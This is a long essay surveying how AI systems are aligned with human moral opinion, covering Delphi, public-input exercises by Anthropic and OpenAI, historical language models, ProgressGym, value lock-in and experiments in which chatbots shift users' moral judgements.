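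Users typed a short description into Delphi and got back a short verdict. The verdict was "it's wrong" for killing a bear, "it's okay" for killing a bear to save a child, and "it's wrong" for killing a bear to please a child.

The journal version of the study, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), reports that Delphi matched the workers' judgements on 92.8 per cent of examples it had not seen. OpenAI's GPT-4, without special training, matched 79.5 per cent. Delphi matched 86.9 per cent even when trained on only a thousandth of the data, so most of the judgements were probably easy to predict. The workers were mostly educated white Americans, so the score measures agreement with a particular group.

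A high score doesn't show which moral principles the verdicts fit. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) points out that a utilitarian and a believer in strict duties will both say that killing four people is worse than killing one, but they disagree about whether to kill one person to save four. In the same study, Delphi's answers to standard questionnaires about morality were somewhat inconsistent but tended to resemble the principles of the groups who had labelled the data.

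Jiang and colleagues took their method from the philosopher John Rawls, who suggested in 1951 that one could study ethics by collecting many people's judgements and looking for patterns. He later added that people should also use general principles of justice to correct these judgements, and philosophers call this back and forth "reflective equilibrium". Delphi does only the first part, finding patterns in people's judgements. Jiang and colleagues say they need not decide whether moral truths exist. If such truths exist, they argue, refining common opinion may lead to them, as science grew out of ordinary perception, and if not, the method still gives a consistent picture of what people think. But scientists did not get from ordinary perception to physics by predicting what most people would say they saw, and a system trained to do that in 1500 would have produced the answer that the sun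 goes round the earth.

Users soon found verdicts that hardly anyone would defend. In an example from the Carnegie Council, an ethics organisation in New York, Delphi labelled spending $15 million on one's children's Christmas presents as okay and spending $15 billion as wasteful. Visitors also got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers, and within days the institute added a disclaimer to the website. Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi labelled eating with the left hand in India as normal, though many Indians find it offensive.

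Delphi's makers also turned the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into 8,094 statements about 213 kinds of people, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with about a hundred of them (1.3 per cent), most often those about poor or homeless people. Some of these answers may have described the world accurately, because the rate fell to 0.2 per cent when the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right". But they counted every disagreement as an error, regardless of what the online workers might have thought about homeless people. So even Delphi's makers did not use majority opinion to decide whether an answer was correct.

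The fullest criticism of Delphi came a month after its release. In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) recall a contest that Francis Galton described in 1907, in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess was very nearly right. Anyone could check the ox's weight, and they think it is a category error to treat morality as if it could be checked in the same way. They add that most people in some parts of Europe are prejudiced against Roma, and that a system trained on public opinion there could repeat the prejudice. Societies have overcome such prejudices through debate and dissent, which an average of people's opinions cannot take part in.

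An ethical pragmatist can accept this conclusion without agreeing that moral questions have no answers. Averages are reliable only under conditions like those of Condorcet's theorem, and moral opinion often doesn't meet them. Averaging people's verdicts also leaves out their reasons.

Jiang and colleagues answer that they were describing moral opinion, not telling anyone what to do. Talat and colleagues reply that a system that gives verdicts on how to act is inevitably prescriptive. For example, when someone entered "drinking coffee if you're Mormon", the output was "you shouldn't". The reply is convincing, particularly because researchers have used Delphi's predictions of opinion as guidance. Jiang and colleagues used them to choose the morally better sentences for computer-written stories, and other researchers used them to steer software agents away from harmful actions in a game.

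Delphi's verdict on factory farming would probably have depended on the wording. Most of the workers presumably ate meat, so it would probably have called "eating bacon" okay, but it would probably have called "keeping a pig in a crate too small to turn around in" wrong. Both could be accurate predictions. A person who notices that she holds both opinions has a reason to reconsider one of them, but a system that returns one verdict at a time doesn't help her do that. It also hides disagreement. If 60 per cent of people think something is acceptable and 40 per cent think it is wrong, a system that gives the most likely verdict will always call it acceptable.

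Jiang and colleagues later built a hybrid version of Delphi that breaks a situation into parts, collects Delphi's judgement of each one, adds ten general rules such as "do not kill", and chooses the overall judgement that conflicts with the fewest of these judgements and rules. They designed it for cases like "performing genocide if it creates jobs", where Delphi made mistakes that people rarely make. A rule against killing would settle the question about pigs only if someone had already decided that the rule applied to pigs.

 

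Delphi's approach comes closest to treating society's current consensus as the moral standard, although its developers reject that standard and the consensus it used was that of one group of Americans.

### Do larger models come closer to average opinion?

Later language models might match average opinion without special training. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) compared 75 model configurations, ranging from 270 million to a trillion parameters, with people's answers in the Moral Machine. In that online experiment, people from 233 countries and territories made 40 million choices about whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash.

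The scenarios varied nine factors, such as the victims' ages and whether they were people or pets. Takemoto measured how much each factor shifted a model's choices and how much it shifted people's choices on average, then combined the nine differences into a single distance. This distance is roughly proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.10. A model ten times as large is therefore about 21 per cent closer to the human average, and halving the distance takes a model about a thousand times as large. Size explained about half of the variation in distance between models. Models that work through a problem at length before answering were also closer to the average, especially if they were small.

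Takemoto had to estimate the size of some commercial models, and nearly all the models came out in 2024 or 2025, so the trend may not hold for later ones. The average human preference is also a questionable target. Participants in the Moral Machine were volunteers, many of them young men, and on average they preferred to spare executives over homeless people and fit people over fat ones. A German government commission said in 2017 that driverless cars must not choose between victims by personal characteristics such as age or sex. If the commission was right, a model that came closer to the average on those factors got worse.

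The results also don't settle the question about meat. Participants strongly preferred sparing people to sparing pets, but someone can share that preference and still think that a pig shouldn't suffer to make meat cheaper.

### Asking the public

Companies have also asked people directly what rules an AI system should follow. Anthropic (2023), which makes the chatbot Claude, invited about 1,000 American adults to help choose rules for a chatbot. The group was roughly representative of the country by age, sex, income and region. Participants used Polis, an online tool in which people vote on short statements and add their own but do not reply to one another. They proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

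Polis sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted, and Anthropic favoured statements that both groups supported. Its measure roughly multiplies the two groups' rates of agreement. A statement with 90 per cent support in each group scores 0.81, while one with 98 per cent in one group and 40 per cent in the other scores 0.39. A large group therefore can't get a statement adopted if a small one rejects it.

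Anthropic turned the results into 75 principles and trained a small experimental model on them. The model did about as well on tests of knowledge and mathematics as one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and it showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes. The exercise had little direct effect on Anthropic's products. In 2024 the company added one principle from it, about respect for disabled people, to the rules for Claude 3.

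OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reported a different exercise in August 2025. More than a thousand people around the world ranked alternative answers to questions on which people's values differ, and OpenAI compared their rankings with the ones its published rules implied. The rankings mostly agreed. Where they didn't, staff drafted changes to the rules, then adopted some and rejected others.

Neither exercise was designed to decide whether factory-farmed meat is wrong. Under Anthropic's method, a rule telling the chatbot to call such meat wrong would need strong support from both groups, which is unlikely in a country where 95 per cent of people eat meat. A rule telling the chatbot to give accurate information about farms might pass and would be sensible, but it would leave the moral question open.

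These exercises apply a cautious version of the present-consensus standard, because they keep only the opinions that rival groups share. They don't meet the method standard. Participants in Anthropic's exercise voted without hearing evidence or one another's reasons, and people outside the United States couldn't vote, although many use Claude. Both companies also kept the final decision for themselves.

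### What people would want if they knew more

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, made a more ambitious proposal in 2004 for a future system powerful enough to reshape the world. To avoid locking in present opinions, the system would follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which he defined as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we want to be, and had grown up further together.

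In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a man asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but he would ask for box B if he knew the diamond was there. Yudkowsky wanted the system to work out humanity's wishes in a similar way, and to act only where the wishes of different people largely agreed.

This proposal is closest to the end-of-inquiry standard, but it concerns what people would want rather than which judgements would survive inquiry. It also differs in that Yudkowsky hoped a machine could estimate the outcome in advance. The estimate would be very hard to check. If the system predicted that people would eventually approve of something that appals nearly everyone today, its developers could not easily tell whether the prediction was correct.

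A follower of Dewey would add that people learn what to value partly by living with the results of their choices. A prediction of what they would think after more reflection can replace that experience only if it also correctly predicts what they would learn.

People who knew exactly how factory-farmed animals live might well condemn the farms, since nearly half of Americans already say they would ban them. But ignorance can't fully explain why people eat the meat, because plenty of farmers and slaughterhouse workers eat it, and they know more about the industry than almost anybody. They also depend on it for their wages, and nobody knows what they would think if they didn't. Yudkowsky's proposal is based on human wishes, so a pig's suffering would count only if people would, on reflection, want it to count.

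### Living with disagreement

Yudkowsky's system would have little to do if people kept disagreeing no matter how much they learned. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues argue that AI researchers should plan for this. Most of the team works at Google DeepMind, though they speak only for themselves. They reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the idea that rational people with enough time and information, and without bias or coercion, would agree on a single ethics. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace and still have a consistent geometry.

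The quilt comes from Rorty, who wrote that moral progress is more like sewing one together than like seeing something true and deep more clearly. Leibo and colleagues point out that people with incompatible values already live together by relying on courts, legislatures and habits of compromise. They want researchers to stop asking how to align AI with human values, as if there were one set of them, and to ask how people can live together. They propose four design principles:

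- **Contextual grounding:** a system should have information about its setting, such as the place, the people's roles and the local customs.
- **Community customisation:** communities should be able to shape the norms of the systems they use, within limits that the wider society sets.
- **Continual adaptation:** a system should keep adjusting to people's approval and disapproval.
- **Polycentric governance:** users, developers, platforms and regulators should share authority over how systems behave.

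Under these principles, no single set of moral views would be right for every AI system. An assistant for pig farmers in Iowa could discuss feed prices without moral comment, while one for a Jain temple could treat eating pork as wrong.

This is an attractive way to handle many differences, such as how bluntly to speak or how to address an elder. The survey evidence on whether disagreement lasts is mixed, but Leibo and colleagues need only claim that some deep disagreements will last, which is very likely.

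It is less clear whether their approach leaves room to criticise a community's norms. If the Woolworth's lunch counter in Greensboro, North Carolina, had used an AI system to take orders in January 1960, the staff and seated customers would all have expected it to refuse to serve Black people, and they would have complained if it hadn't. A system that had plenty of local information and adapted to approval and disapproval would have learned to refuse.

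Leibo and colleagues have several replies. The wider society limits what communities may do, so a federal rule could have overridden the store's. The Black students who sat down at the counter that February were also expressing disapproval, and the system should have responded to them too. Woolworth's began serving Black customers there in July, after months of protest and lost sales. These replies explain how a norm can change, but they give no reason to say that the students were already right in February. Like Railton's account of moral change, they offer little to pigs, because pigs can't protest.

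*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes moral talk as a kind of social pressure, which people use to claim that a norm is exceptionally important and applies very widely. According to the paper, a pragmatist asks whether a proposition is useful for some purpose, not whether it is true. On this account, the students could criticise segregation and segregationists could criticise the students, and we would need to know whose purposes matter before we could say which criticism was more useful. Pragmatists such as Misak and Putnam avoid this difficulty by distinguishing what a community accepts from what it has good reason to accept.

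Leibo and colleagues deny that they are relativists, saying that norms vary but researchers can rigorously study how people manage conflict. This is true, but a society can manage conflict effectively by frightening people into silence. To explain what is wrong with that, they could borrow Anderson's argument that people reason badly about a rule when they ignore the experience of those living under it. Their four principles allow this, but they would then be judging norms by the method standard. As it stands, their approach fits none of the three standards, because it concerns peaceful coexistence, not which moral judgements are true or warranted. In practice, a system that adapted to each community would often repeat that community's present consensus.

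### Fair principles

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, also expects moral disagreement to last, but he wants principles that people on all sides can regard as fair. In "Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment" (2020), he argues that developers don't have to find the true moral theory first. He discusses three ways to look for fair principles: building on values that different traditions already share, such as human rights; using Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing their position in society; and combining people's views by voting or deliberation.

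In experiments published in 2023, Gabriel and several colleagues tested the veil of ignorance with about 2,500 people. Participants chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help a group harvest trees in a game. Those who didn't know how well placed they would be were more likely to choose one that favored the worst off, and most kept their choice after learning their position. The experiments show that people can use the method, though the game is much simpler than a dispute about abortion.

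In "A matter of principle?" (2025), Gabriel and Geoff Keeling criticise two common goals for AI systems: following the user's intentions, and being helpful, honest and harmless. They think both goals give too little guidance when a system affects several people with different interests. For example, when an employer uses an AI system to sort job applications, the applicants' claims matter as well as the employer's intentions. Gabriel and Keeling argue that developers must be able to justify a system's behaviour to everyone it affects, and that the right principles are those a fair process would produce.

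What people would choose behind a veil of ignorance about factory farming depends on who is counted as having moral claims. If they didn't know whether they would be humans or pigs, they would surely abolish factory farms. Rawls assumed that they know they are human, and in that case they might prefer an AI system that gives people honest information and lets them decide. Shared values don't settle the question either, because most moral traditions condemn pointless cruelty to animals, but people disagree about whether cheap meat is a good enough reason for the suffering.

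This approach doesn't fit any of the three standards, because a fair decision can still be mistaken. A society of meat-eaters could follow a fair process among its members and still permit a terrible wrong. Gabriel can reply that a company has no right to impose its own moral theory on the public, even a correct one. That is a good reply on the question of what companies may do, but it doesn't settle whether a user should eat meat.

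### What the companies' documents say

Both Anthropic and OpenAI publish long documents about how their models should behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which the company uses in training, favours good judgement over strict rules. Anthropic writes that "good values" doesn't mean a fixed set of correct ones. It uses words such as "good" and "ethical" in their ordinary sense and leaves open whether they refer to a universal truth, some privileged human consensus or something more complicated. It wants Claude to approach moral questions with the rigour and humility it would bring to open scientific ones, and to treat moral intuitions as evidence.

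These views are fallibilist, and Anthropic applies them to itself. It expects parts of the document to look "misguided and perhaps even deeply wrong in retrospect". For the same reason, it asks Claude to put human oversight above its other values for now, so that people can notice and correct any bad values that training may have given a model by accident.

Anthropic lets Claude reach unusual conclusions when it discusses ethics, but wants it to have a very strong tendency to act in conventional ways and to respect norms that most people share, such as those against murder and torture. If an argument leads to a conclusion that seriously conflicts with such norms, Claude should suspect the argument, as should a surgeon who finds a seemingly flawless case for killing one patient to save five. Anthropic's approach is therefore close to the method standard in discussion, but defers heavily to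 present consensus in conduct.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains more rules and offers no theory of moral truth. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as a formal framework for model behaviour. Under the Spec, a model should respond to most moral questions by presenting relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a side. But it should clearly say that violations of fundamental human rights, such as slavery and genocide, are wrong. It should not take it upon itself to enforce morality. Developers can adapt a model to local tastes but cannot override the more important rules.

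On contested questions the two companies give similar instructions. Anthropic wants Claude to present the main views fairly and, by default, not to volunteer its own opinion on issues where informed people disagree because of their values. It also warns against false balance where the evidence is clear. A user who asks about factory farming should therefore get the arguments on both sides from either company's model, along with accurate facts about how the animals live. Claude may give the animals more attention, because Anthropic lists the interests of non-human beings among the things it should weigh. Either model should provide a bacon recipe on request. These are predictions based on the documents, and Anthropic admits that its models don't always behave as intended.

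A good reason for this reticence is that if one company's model persuaded a hundred million people of the same view, their agreement would be no better evidence for it than the model's opinion. Users who hear good arguments on both sides can still judge independently.

The difficulty is deciding which questions count as contested. OpenAI's model should condemn slavery without hesitation today because hardly anyone defends it. In 1790, members of Parliament, bishops and newspaper editors disagreed about the slave trade, so a company that relied on informed opinion would have treated the question as contested. If a Londoner had asked the company's assistant whether the trade was wrong, it would have summarized Clarkson's evidence and the planters' reply equally fairly.

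## What should an AI system do when moral opinion changes?

An AI assistant that treated the slave trade as a contested question in 1790 would have been badly out of date by 1833, when the British Parliament voted to end slavery itself. Its developers could have updated it whenever opinion changed, but it would also have picked up fashions and mistakes. They could have tried to predict where opinion was heading and updated the assistant in advance. If enough people had asked the assistant for advice, its answers would also have influenced the opinion it was meant to follow.

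### Systems fixed at one date

Researchers have built historical language models, which are trained only on text written before a chosen date. Telling a modern model to pretend the year is 1913 is no substitute, because it has been trained on text about later events, and some of that information appears in its answers.

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model trained on English text from 1700 to 1913. Nearly 98 per cent of the text came from books in Harvard's library. The rest included parliamentary debates and trials at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court. The researchers also had to train the model to answer questions. The usual examples would have introduced modern attitudes, so they built each example answer from words in a document written before 1913, plus a few common words such as "the". They tested the model on descriptions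 of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. It assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after its 1913 cutoff, whereas a modern model assigned similar probabilities across all periods.

The largest of these models is talkie, described in *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026). Its developers trained it on books, newspapers, patents and court decisions published before 1930, though Luo and colleagues note that it could still name the American president of 1936. A team of economic historians made several versions of Ranke-4B with different cutoff dates. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes much smaller models trained on Polish text, mostly from periodicals.

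| Model | Parameters | Training text | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | 1913 to 1946, depending on the version |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | 1913 |
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 1930 |
| Wieszcz-XIX (largest model) | 0.35 billion | about 6.7 billion tokens | 1918 |

Most tests of models trained on historical text concern language and factual knowledge, so there is little firm evidence about the moral views they express. Kocur warns that the Polish models reproduce the prejudices of their period, including antisemitic statements, but does not measure how often. Such models might also repeat support for eugenic sterilisation. The court decisions in talkie's training text probably include the 1927 ruling in which Holmes approved Carrie Buck's sterilisation. Pius XI condemned eugenic sterilisation in December 1930,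 too late for talkie's developers to include it.

### A biased sample of the past

A historical model's answers can misrepresent what people used to think, because many people's opinions are missing from its training data. In the decades before the Civil War, several southern states made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read, so a model trained on American books from that period would reflect slaveholders' opinions far more than those of the people they enslaved. Libraries also kept only some of what people published, and later projects scanned only some of that.

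Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, add that training a model may blur the differences that did survive in print. They note that people in 1876 differed from one another as much as people do now, so asking for "the Victorian view" risks caricature. Their benchmark has 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831–1930, and each question specifies a date and usually a kind of writer. They sought out books by women, the autobiography of a man who had been enslaved, and English books published in cities such as Bombay and Tokyo.

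For one question, a model must say how important the British official Thomas Macaulay was to the beginnings of Western education in India, answering as the Indian nationalist Baman Das Basu might have in 1922. Basu wrote that Indians themselves had led the way and founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay wrote his famous memorandum. One of the wrong answers comes from an 1882 colonial government report, which gave Macaulay the credit. People in the period held both opinions, so a model that presented either as the view of the time would mislead its users.

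Underwood and colleagues checked which possible answer each model gave the highest probability. On the questions that asked for a passage from a particular viewpoint, talkie ranked a correct answer highest about 25 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for a version trained on web text and 9 per cent for a much larger modern model. Each question has three to seven wrong answers, so random guessing would usually be right 12.5 to 25 per cent of the time. The wrong answers were meant to be tempting, and modern models may have ranked them higher because some are in modern English. When the models had to write their own answers, modern commercial models did better than the historical ones, though none was fully convincing.

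### Talking to 1930

Even an unreliable picture of the past can change people's minds about it. In a 2026 experiment by Yakura and colleagues, 240 people answered questions about how moral people used to be. Half then talked freely with talkie and half with a current model, GPT-5.5. Next, they played a game in which they predicted whether their model would call each of four morally contested situations good, bad or neither, and what reasons it would give. Finally, they answered the questions about the past again.

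People who talked with talkie became less inclined to think the past was more moral than the present. They also reported more reflection and more change in their view of the past than those who talked with GPT-5.5.

Apart from the difference in dates, talkie is smaller than the other model and less able to keep a long conversation coherent, so the researchers relied mainly on the game. Participants may still have thought less of 1930 because talkie was less articulate. The version of talkie trained on web text has the same number of parameters as the 1930 version and might make a fairer comparison.

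It is also unclear whether participants ended up with a more accurate view. The surveys that Mastroianni and Gilbert used to show that moral decline is an illusion go back only to the middle of the twentieth century and mostly concern everyday kindness. Someone can learn that writers in the 1920s had ugly opinions about race without learning whether people then were kinder to their neighbours. The experiment does suggest that people could usefully question an outdated system about the views of its time, though few would want its advice.

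### Change or noise?

A system that follows moral opinion has to tell whether people have changed their minds or just answered the same question differently. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Moral Change or Noise?* by asking people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. They described the patients by eight features, including how many children depended on them, how many years of life they would gain, how long they had waited, how much they used to drink and how many violent crimes they had committed.

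Participants made 60 choices in each of up to five sessions over about two weeks. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features reordered each time so that people would not recognise the repeats. The results cover the 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed attention checks. On average, they changed their answer to the same choice between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the choice. They changed it less often when nearly every feature favoured one patient and more often when the features favoured different patients.

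Some of this inconsistency must be carelessness. Suppose nobody's opinion changes but each answer has a 10 per cent chance of being a slip. If we ask everyone the same question twice, 18 per cent (2 × 0.1 × 0.9) will give two different answers, whether the questions are an hour or two weeks apart. Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session, and found that a person's models from two sessions agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were. The correlation between agreement and the time between sessions was only −0.12, but slips alone would not have produced it.

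The instability also affected AI models trained on the choices. The researchers trained small neural networks to predict each participant's decisions. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were least consistent on both measures than for the 147 who were most consistent. The gap was 5 points when a single language model learned from everyone's choices. In three of the four tests, predictions for the inconsistent group also got worse with time after training.

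Developers could give more weight to people's latest choices, or treat irregular choices as noise and ignore them. Which is better depends on why the choices changed. Many participants came to rely on fewer features as the study went on. They may have been getting tired, or worked out what they thought was important. A woman who stops marking patients down for heavy drinking may have decided that addiction is an illness, or she may have stopped reading that line. Her choices will be the same either way, so developers can't tell which happened from data about choices alone, however much they collect.

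A system that ignores irregular answers will also ignore the first people to change their minds for good reasons, because their answers look irregular too. If a system had learned from Pennsylvania Quakers in 1738 and discarded unusual answers, it would have discarded Benjamin Lay's opposition to slavery.

Keswani and colleagues want researchers to ask people for their reasons as well. This would help, though people often find reasons for an opinion after adopting it. A better sign of a reasoned change is that the person can name something she learned that counted against her old view, as LaFollette could when he gave up his prejudices. National surveys have the same limitation as the kidney choices. The recent fall in Republicans' acceptance of same-sex relations was much too large to come from slips, which mostly cancel out among many respondents. But the figures don't show whether those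 people had learned something that counted against their old view.

### Following, predicting and co-evolving

A more ambitious idea is to train AI systems on how moral opinion has changed in the past so that they can keep up with future changes or anticipate them. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, call this "progress alignment" and offer a set of tests for it. They worry that systems trained only on current preferences will reinforce moral mistakes that nobody has noticed yet.

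They describe the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of acting on incomplete information. At step *n*, people have values *s*ₙ, which the system cannot observe directly. The system takes an action *a*ₙ, such as asking a question, and observes an answer *ω*ₙ. People's values then change to *s*ₙ₊₁, with probabilities that may depend on *a*ₙ. A utility function *U* scores the whole sequence.

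In ProgressGym each step is a century, from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, and language models stand in for the people. The researchers took Meta's Llama 3 in two sizes and trained it further on text from each century, which gave them 18 models. These are not historical language models in the strict sense, because Llama 3 had already been trained on modern text. A questionnaire gives every model 19 scores for its moral attitudes and its general view of the world. The similarity of two models is the cosine of the angle between their lists of scores, which is 1 when the lists are proportional. There are three tasks:

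- **Follow:** the system learns from each century's answers in turn, and its score is the sum of its similarities to the century it has just reached.
- **Predict:** the system learns in the same way but earns more for resembling later centuries.
- **Co-evolve:** the model that stands in for people also learns from the system's answers, and the score depends on how closely that model then resembles later centuries.

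In the second and third tasks, each century contributes the system's highest similarity to that century or any later one, and the score is the total. With only three centuries, a system with similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, from earliest to latest, scores 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 2.4. One with 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 scores 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.7, because it is closest to the last century.

The simplest baseline retrains the system on each century's preferences as they arrive. The others extrapolate, by continuing either the straight line through the last two centuries' preferences or the curve through the last three. Each preference between two answers counts as +1 or −1. If it was −1 in the eighteenth century and +1 in the nineteenth, the straight line gives +3 for the twentieth, which the system treats as a strong preference. These were the best scores with direct preference optimisation, a method that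 trains a model directly on people's choices between answers:

| Task | Maximum | Current preferences | Straight line | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 8 | 7.0 | 6.9 | 6.7 |
| Predict | 45 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 30.1 |
| Co-evolve | 45 | 36.7 | 36.5 | 39.0 |

Extrapolation did slightly worse than following current preferences on Predict, the task meant to test prediction. It did better with an older method, which first trains a separate model of people's preferences and then uses it to reward the system. With that method, extrapolation scored 29.5 on Predict and the simplest baseline scored 23.3. But the method sometimes damaged the system so badly that it could no longer follow instructions, so extrapolation may have scored higher because it was more stable. Qiu and colleagues call all these results exploratory.

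The high scores on Follow are also less impressive than they look. On some groups of questions, the models for different centuries gave similar answers, so a system could score well without following any change in moral views. When the researchers asked the thirteenth-century model about God and the king, it answered that in many monarchies people regard the king as God's appointee. That sounds more like a modern encyclopedia than a medieval monk describing his own king.

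### Is a predicted opinion a better one?

The main difficulty is that moral opinion can shift towards terrible views, and better models would not remove it. In the early 1930s American states were still adopting compulsory sterilisation laws. A system that extrapolated the trend in 1932 would have become more favourable to compulsory sterilisation, and for some years its prediction would have seemed correct.

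ProgressGym's scoring could not have detected the mistake. ProgressGym says that it assumes nothing about the direction of moral progress. It favours no particular value, but it measures progress by closeness to the values of later centuries, and so assumes that later values are better. In effect, it applies the present-consensus standard with a later date. Yudkowsky's proposal is at least designed to avoid this, because it concerns what people would want if they knew more, and people may come to want something without knowing more.

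Extrapolation also can't produce ideas that nobody has had yet. Before activists popularised the term "sexual harassment", a questionnaire about work would probably not have mentioned it, so there would have been no trend to extrapolate. ProgressGym acknowledges this problem and describes new concepts as a main cause of moral progress. It suggests that AI systems might help by doing moral philosophy.

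Suppose a forecaster could reliably tell us that most people in 2100 will condemn factory farming. We would want to know why. If the reason is how the pigs live, we can already examine that without the forecast. If the reason is that people switched from pork to something cheaper and then found it easy to disapprove, their opinion gives us little reason to agree. The forecast would be most useful if people in 2100 will have discovered something we can't yet find out, perhaps about what pigs feel. But a trend in past opinion is unlikely to reveal what they will discover.

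### When people follow the system

So far, people's moral opinions have mostly changed independently of the AI systems that learn from them. If people also take advice from a system, it may be learning from opinions it helped to form. Some researchers fear that this could cause value lock-in, in which one set of values becomes very hard to revise. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025), a later study by the lead researcher on ProgressGym, examines this risk.

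In their mathematical model, one AI system and *N* − 1 people all try to estimate the same unknown number. Each person regularly makes her own measurement, which is right on average but somewhat inaccurate. She reports her overall estimate to the system, which combines everyone's estimates and announces the result. She then adjusts her estimate in response. The system gives each person's stated confidence a weight *λ*₁, and each person gives the system's stated confidence a weight *λ*₂. A weight of 1 means trusting someone else's estimate as much as one's own.

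The trouble is that each side treats the other as an independent source. When a woman hears the system's estimate, she doesn't realise that her own earlier opinion is part of it, so she counts that opinion twice. The system then learns from her increased confidence and passes it on to everyone else. Each time confidence makes this round trip, it is multiplied by

(*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂.

If this product is less than 1, the echo dies away and the measurements eventually lead everyone to the right answer. If it is greater than 1, the echo grows exponentially, while new measurements add only a fixed amount of confidence at each step. The group therefore becomes certain of an answer based on its earliest measurements, and that answer will almost surely be wrong. With 100 people and one system, the product exceeds 1 when both weights are above 0.1. When the researchers ran 15 simulations with a product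 of 1.1, the group settled on a false answer every time.

This result depends on the system becoming more confident as it gains users, as if each one provided independent evidence. If its developers set *λ*₁ to 1/100 for 100 people, the product would equal *λ*₂, and lock-in would occur only if people trusted the system more than themselves. The model also assumes that people never talk to each other and that there is a right answer. But the double counting would be a problem on any view of morality, because agreement is evidence only when people's opinions are independent.

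Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process using 100 copies of a small language model. They gave the copies opinions from a Reddit debating forum on questions such as whether a falling population would be good for the young. The copies repeatedly consulted an "authority", which was the same language model summarising their opinions. On all four topics, their opinions converged near one end of the scale. The researchers had told the copies how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence, so the simulation illustrates the danger but doesn't show how likely it is.

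The third part of the study used real conversations from WildChat, a collection of messages that about 167,000 people sent to versions of ChatGPT over a year. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in the users' own messages. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. On their main measure, the trend in variety turned downwards at each of three dates when a new version replaced an old one. Among the most active users, new versions were associated with less variety in all six analyses, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

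The researchers treat this as early evidence and say they don't know why variety fell when the versions changed. The measure also covers only which ideas people mention, not what they think of them. Someone who stops asking a chatbot about abortion and starts asking about tax may still hold the same opinions on both.

### Two chatbots with opposite principles

Experiments give clearer evidence that a chatbot can change people's moral opinions. For *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), Lyu, Kim and colleagues built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One argued from duties and rules, and the other from the total good an action produces. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas on their own. A week later, each person discussed the same dilemmas with one of the two chatbots, chosen at random, exchanging about 49 messages, and judged them again. Two weeks after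 that, they judged the dilemmas once more without help.

The researchers scored each person separately on concern with rules and concern with consequences, so that one score could rise without the other falling. Before the conversations, the two groups were alike. Afterwards, the people who had talked to the rule-based chatbot scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on rules than the other group, which puts their average member above roughly 82 per cent of that group. The other group scored 0.98 standard deviations higher on consequences.

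After two weeks these differences were 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues describe the decay as slight, although the first difference had shrunk by about two-fifths. Still, it is remarkable that so much remained after a single session. Participants may have partly remembered their conclusions about the same 20 dilemmas, so new dilemmas would better test whether their general outlook had changed. In a second experiment, such shifts also affected people's views of social and political policies.

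The same procedure moved people towards whichever outlook the researchers had chosen, so agreement produced this way would be little evidence for either outlook. But the results don't show that the chatbots made anyone's judgement worse. Neither group lost its concern for the principles its chatbot did not defend, and LaFollette might say that each group had learned to notice something new.

### Ways of updating a system

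Developers could write a system's rules down, date them and set a time for reviewing them, much like the expiring laws that Evan Williams praises. People could then see what had changed and ask why, which they can't easily do when a system's values drift through retraining on users' preferences. If an assistant told users in 2036 that its rules dated from 2026, they would also have a reason to be careful with its advice. However, bad rules would stay in force until the review. A ten-year review cycle might have kept the assistant of 1790 neutral about the slave trade until 1800. More frequent reviews would shorten the delay, but the rules could then change more often because of a passing mood or an organised campaign.

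A system could instead avoid taking sides and report the range of opinion. Asked about same-sex relations, it could give the latest poll results, describe how they have changed and add that opinion differs greatly between countries. New surveys would keep the answer up to date. A person who learns that her view is unusual, or that it was unusual fifty years ago, has some reason to reconsider it. But she may simply join the majority, and her answer to the next survey would then look like further support for its view. The range also includes only recorded opinions, so in South Carolina in 1860 it would have left out the enslaved majority. A woman there who asked whether slavery was wrong would also have received percentages instead of the answer she needed.

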